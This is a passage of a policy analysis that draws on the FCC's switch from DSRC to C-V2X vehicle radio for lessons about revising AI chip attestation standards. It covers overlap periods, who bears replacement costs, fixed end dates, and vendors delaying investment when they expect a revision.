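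### Too early, too late or overtaken

One explanation is that the FCC chose a technology too early. It reserved the band nine years before the industry could use it, and in 2020 it noted that the planned services had not materialised in two decades. But DSRC worked, both in Ann Arbor and abroad. The early decision was a problem mainly because others later wanted the spectrum. The FCC estimated that opening 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi would bring $17.2 billion in benefits from 2023 to 2025. The Department of Transportation countered that vehicle radio could eventually bring more than $800 billion. The FCC rejected part of that estimate because it included crash costs that the spectrum change wouldn't affect.

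Another explanation is that the mandate came too late. A driver gains from vehicle-to-vehicle radio only when the other car has it too. If a share *s* of cars is equipped, about *s*² of encounters involve two equipped cars. The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles, so with 25,000 equipped Cadillacs, about one encounter in 125 million would involve two equipped cars. No carmaker could offer its first customers much benefit from the radio, which is a strong reason for a mandate. Even under NHTSA's proposal, it would have taken about 12 years, until 2035, for half of encounters to involve two equipped cars.

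General Motors announced Cadillacs with vehicle-to-vehicle radios in 2014, soon after NHTSA said it was considering a mandate, which suggests that a firm rule might have worked. NHTSA then took more than two years to publish a proposal, eight days before a change of president. Volkswagen's decision to fit radios to the Golf is the main evidence against the idea that carmakers needed a mandate, because the EU didn't have one either, though one popular model isn't enough to create a national network.

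The third explanation is that better technology arrived. The FCC argued in the Federal Register (2024) that radar, cameras and other sensors already provided many of the planned safety functions. That probably reduced the value of vehicle radio, although sensors can't see round corners. C-V2X can't explain the delay before 2017, and it has not spread quickly since the FCC chose it. The Department of Transportation (USDOT) was in the last of its five phases of development with DSRC when the FCC made that decision, but by September 2022 it was back in the second phase with C-V2X. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) reported that test sites in Texas and Utah had held demonstrations of their readiness to operate, and that Arizona had yet to hold its own.

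The late mandate is the main explanation, but carmakers also had good reason to doubt that the spectrum would remain available. General Motors and Toyota both cited this doubt when they paused their plans. One agency was proposing to require DSRC while another was considering reassigning its spectrum, and neither could settle the matter alone. Chip rules could have the same problem if the Commerce Department required one form of attestation and the Defense Department bought another.

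### Overlap periods and translation

A standard that few people have adopted is easy to replace, as the FCC's first choice for colour television was. Once millions of devices depend on a standard, the old and new versions usually have to coexist for a while, as they did during Wi-Fi's interim repair.

From February 2025, the FCC would issue new vehicle radio licences only for C-V2X, but existing DSRC licensees could continue until December 2026. If the two systems interfered with each other, the newer licensee had to protect the older one. A trade association wanted 10 megahertz kept for DSRC in the meantime, but the FCC refused because many old devices would have needed modification for a temporary arrangement.

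The FCC was more lenient about radios already in cars. Utah's transport department had explained that it couldn't turn its units off remotely, and the FCC expected the remaining ones to cause little interference. Old AI chips are a bigger risk because smugglers can imitate them. During the overlap, a verifier could therefore accept the old format only from a fixed list of chips sold before the first date. A smuggler might still copy a listed chip, but the verifier would notice if the same chip reported from two places.

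Parts of an old standard can sometimes be reused when it is replaced. A vehicle radio built for DSRC can't read a C-V2X signal, but Department of Transportation officials told GAO that some of the standards written for DSRC applications could carry over. Chip designers could likewise keep the contents of a location report separate from its signature, so that changing the signature method doesn't require new auditing software.

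A converter that translates old reports into the new format would also help, but every verifier would have to trust it, and an attacker who stole its key could forge reports for any number of chips. The regulator should therefore shut the converter down when the overlap between the two standards ends.

### Who pays for the replacement

USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025) puts the cost of upgrading 125 roadside units near Nashville at about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each. Researchers estimated that converting more than 2,000 vehicles and 75 roadside sites in Ann Arbor would take at least $14 million and two years.

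Utah wanted the companies and users who gained the spectrum to pay. The FCC declined, because licensees don't own their frequencies and it saw no practical way to collect money from everyone who uses Wi-Fi. It also thought states could buy the new equipment within their normal budgets. It expected the transition to cost less than $500 million, and even that amount would have been only 3% of the benefits it expected from Wi-Fi. The change could therefore be worthwhile for the country and still leave the states that had adopted early with a loss.

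Compensation is easier when it is clear who gains. When the FCC moved satellite companies out of part of another band, the C-band, the mobile-phone companies that won the spectrum at auction paid for the move. They also paid the satellite companies bonuses of up to $9.7 billion for finishing early, and the move was finished about two years ahead of the ordinary deadline.

There are few AI chip vendors, so a regulator could easily bill them for replacing flawed hardware. Suppose a flawed security module costs $200 to replace on each of a million chips. A fee of $20 on each of the next 10 million chips would cover the $200 million total. The regulator should pay only owners whose chips met the standard when they bought them, since otherwise it would reward companies that had ignored the standard.

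### A published end date

Under rules the FCC (2024) published in December 2024, DSRC operations end on 14 December 2026 and any remaining licences cancel automatically. Automatic cancellation makes delay harder than it was with British smart meters, where ministers postponed the cut-off four times. The FCC (2025) explained that it counted the two years from the rules' publication, not from when they took effect, because it had already given adequate notice. The agency is using published dates again for the upper C-band. *FCC Sends 2027 Upper C-Band Auction Plan Into Motion* (Langan, 2026) reports that a November notice set dates by which satellite operators must migrate.

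An end date is fair only if owners can buy the replacement in time. One state agency ordered 750 C-V2X units, mostly in 2021, and had received 279 by June 2022. For AI chips, the countdown should start when at least two vendors are selling compliant products in volume. If it started when the new specification came out, and the specification required a new circuit, 33 months of the countdown would pass on the middle design calendar before anyone could buy a compliant chip.

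### When vendors expect another revision

Replacing a standard often can teach vendors to wait for the next version. Suppose a circuit costs $60 million to design and would earn $2 million a month for five years. The regulator then announces that it will decide in a year whether to drop the standard, and the vendor thinks the chance is 50%. If the regulator drops it, the circuit earns nothing more. The expected profits, in millions of dollars, are

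investing now: 24 + 0.5 × 96 − 60 = 12

waiting a year: 0.5 × (96 − 60) = 18

The vendor waits, even though investing now would be profitable on average. If every vendor does the same, nobody has the feature that year, and the regulator learns nothing about how it performs.

The best evidence for this effect comes from vehicle radio. Of the 23 transport organisations that GAO questioned, 20 agreed that past federal actions had helped limit investment. This is opinion from a small, hand-picked group, and some members had reason to blame the government for their own caution. But one carmaker's reasoning fits the example closely. It had no plans to install C-V2X because cars last 15 to 20 years and a later version might not work with the first. The industry writes those versions itself, so frequent revision can deter buyers even when no regulator is involved.

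A fixed schedule only partly avoids the problem, although supporters of regular revision argue that it is enough for vendors to know when a standard might change. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, reviews its standards at least every five years and may confirm, revise or withdraw them. A schedule protects vendors from surprises just after a review, but as the next one approaches, a vendor has less guaranteed time to recover its costs, so it has more reason to wait.

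A promise to keep accepting existing designs works better. In the example, suppose the regulator agrees to accept circuits designed before the decision for a year after it drops the standard. Investing now would then yield $24 million, against $18 million for waiting. Any promise longer than six months would make investing now the better choice. The drawback is another year of chips with the inferior design, which may be tolerable if the design is only slow or awkward. The promise shouldn't cover a serious security flaw, so vendors would still bear that risk.

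The regulator also needs a deadline for its own decision. A carmaker that sensibly waited for the FCC to decide the future of the vehicle band would have waited 11 years, from 2013 to 2024.
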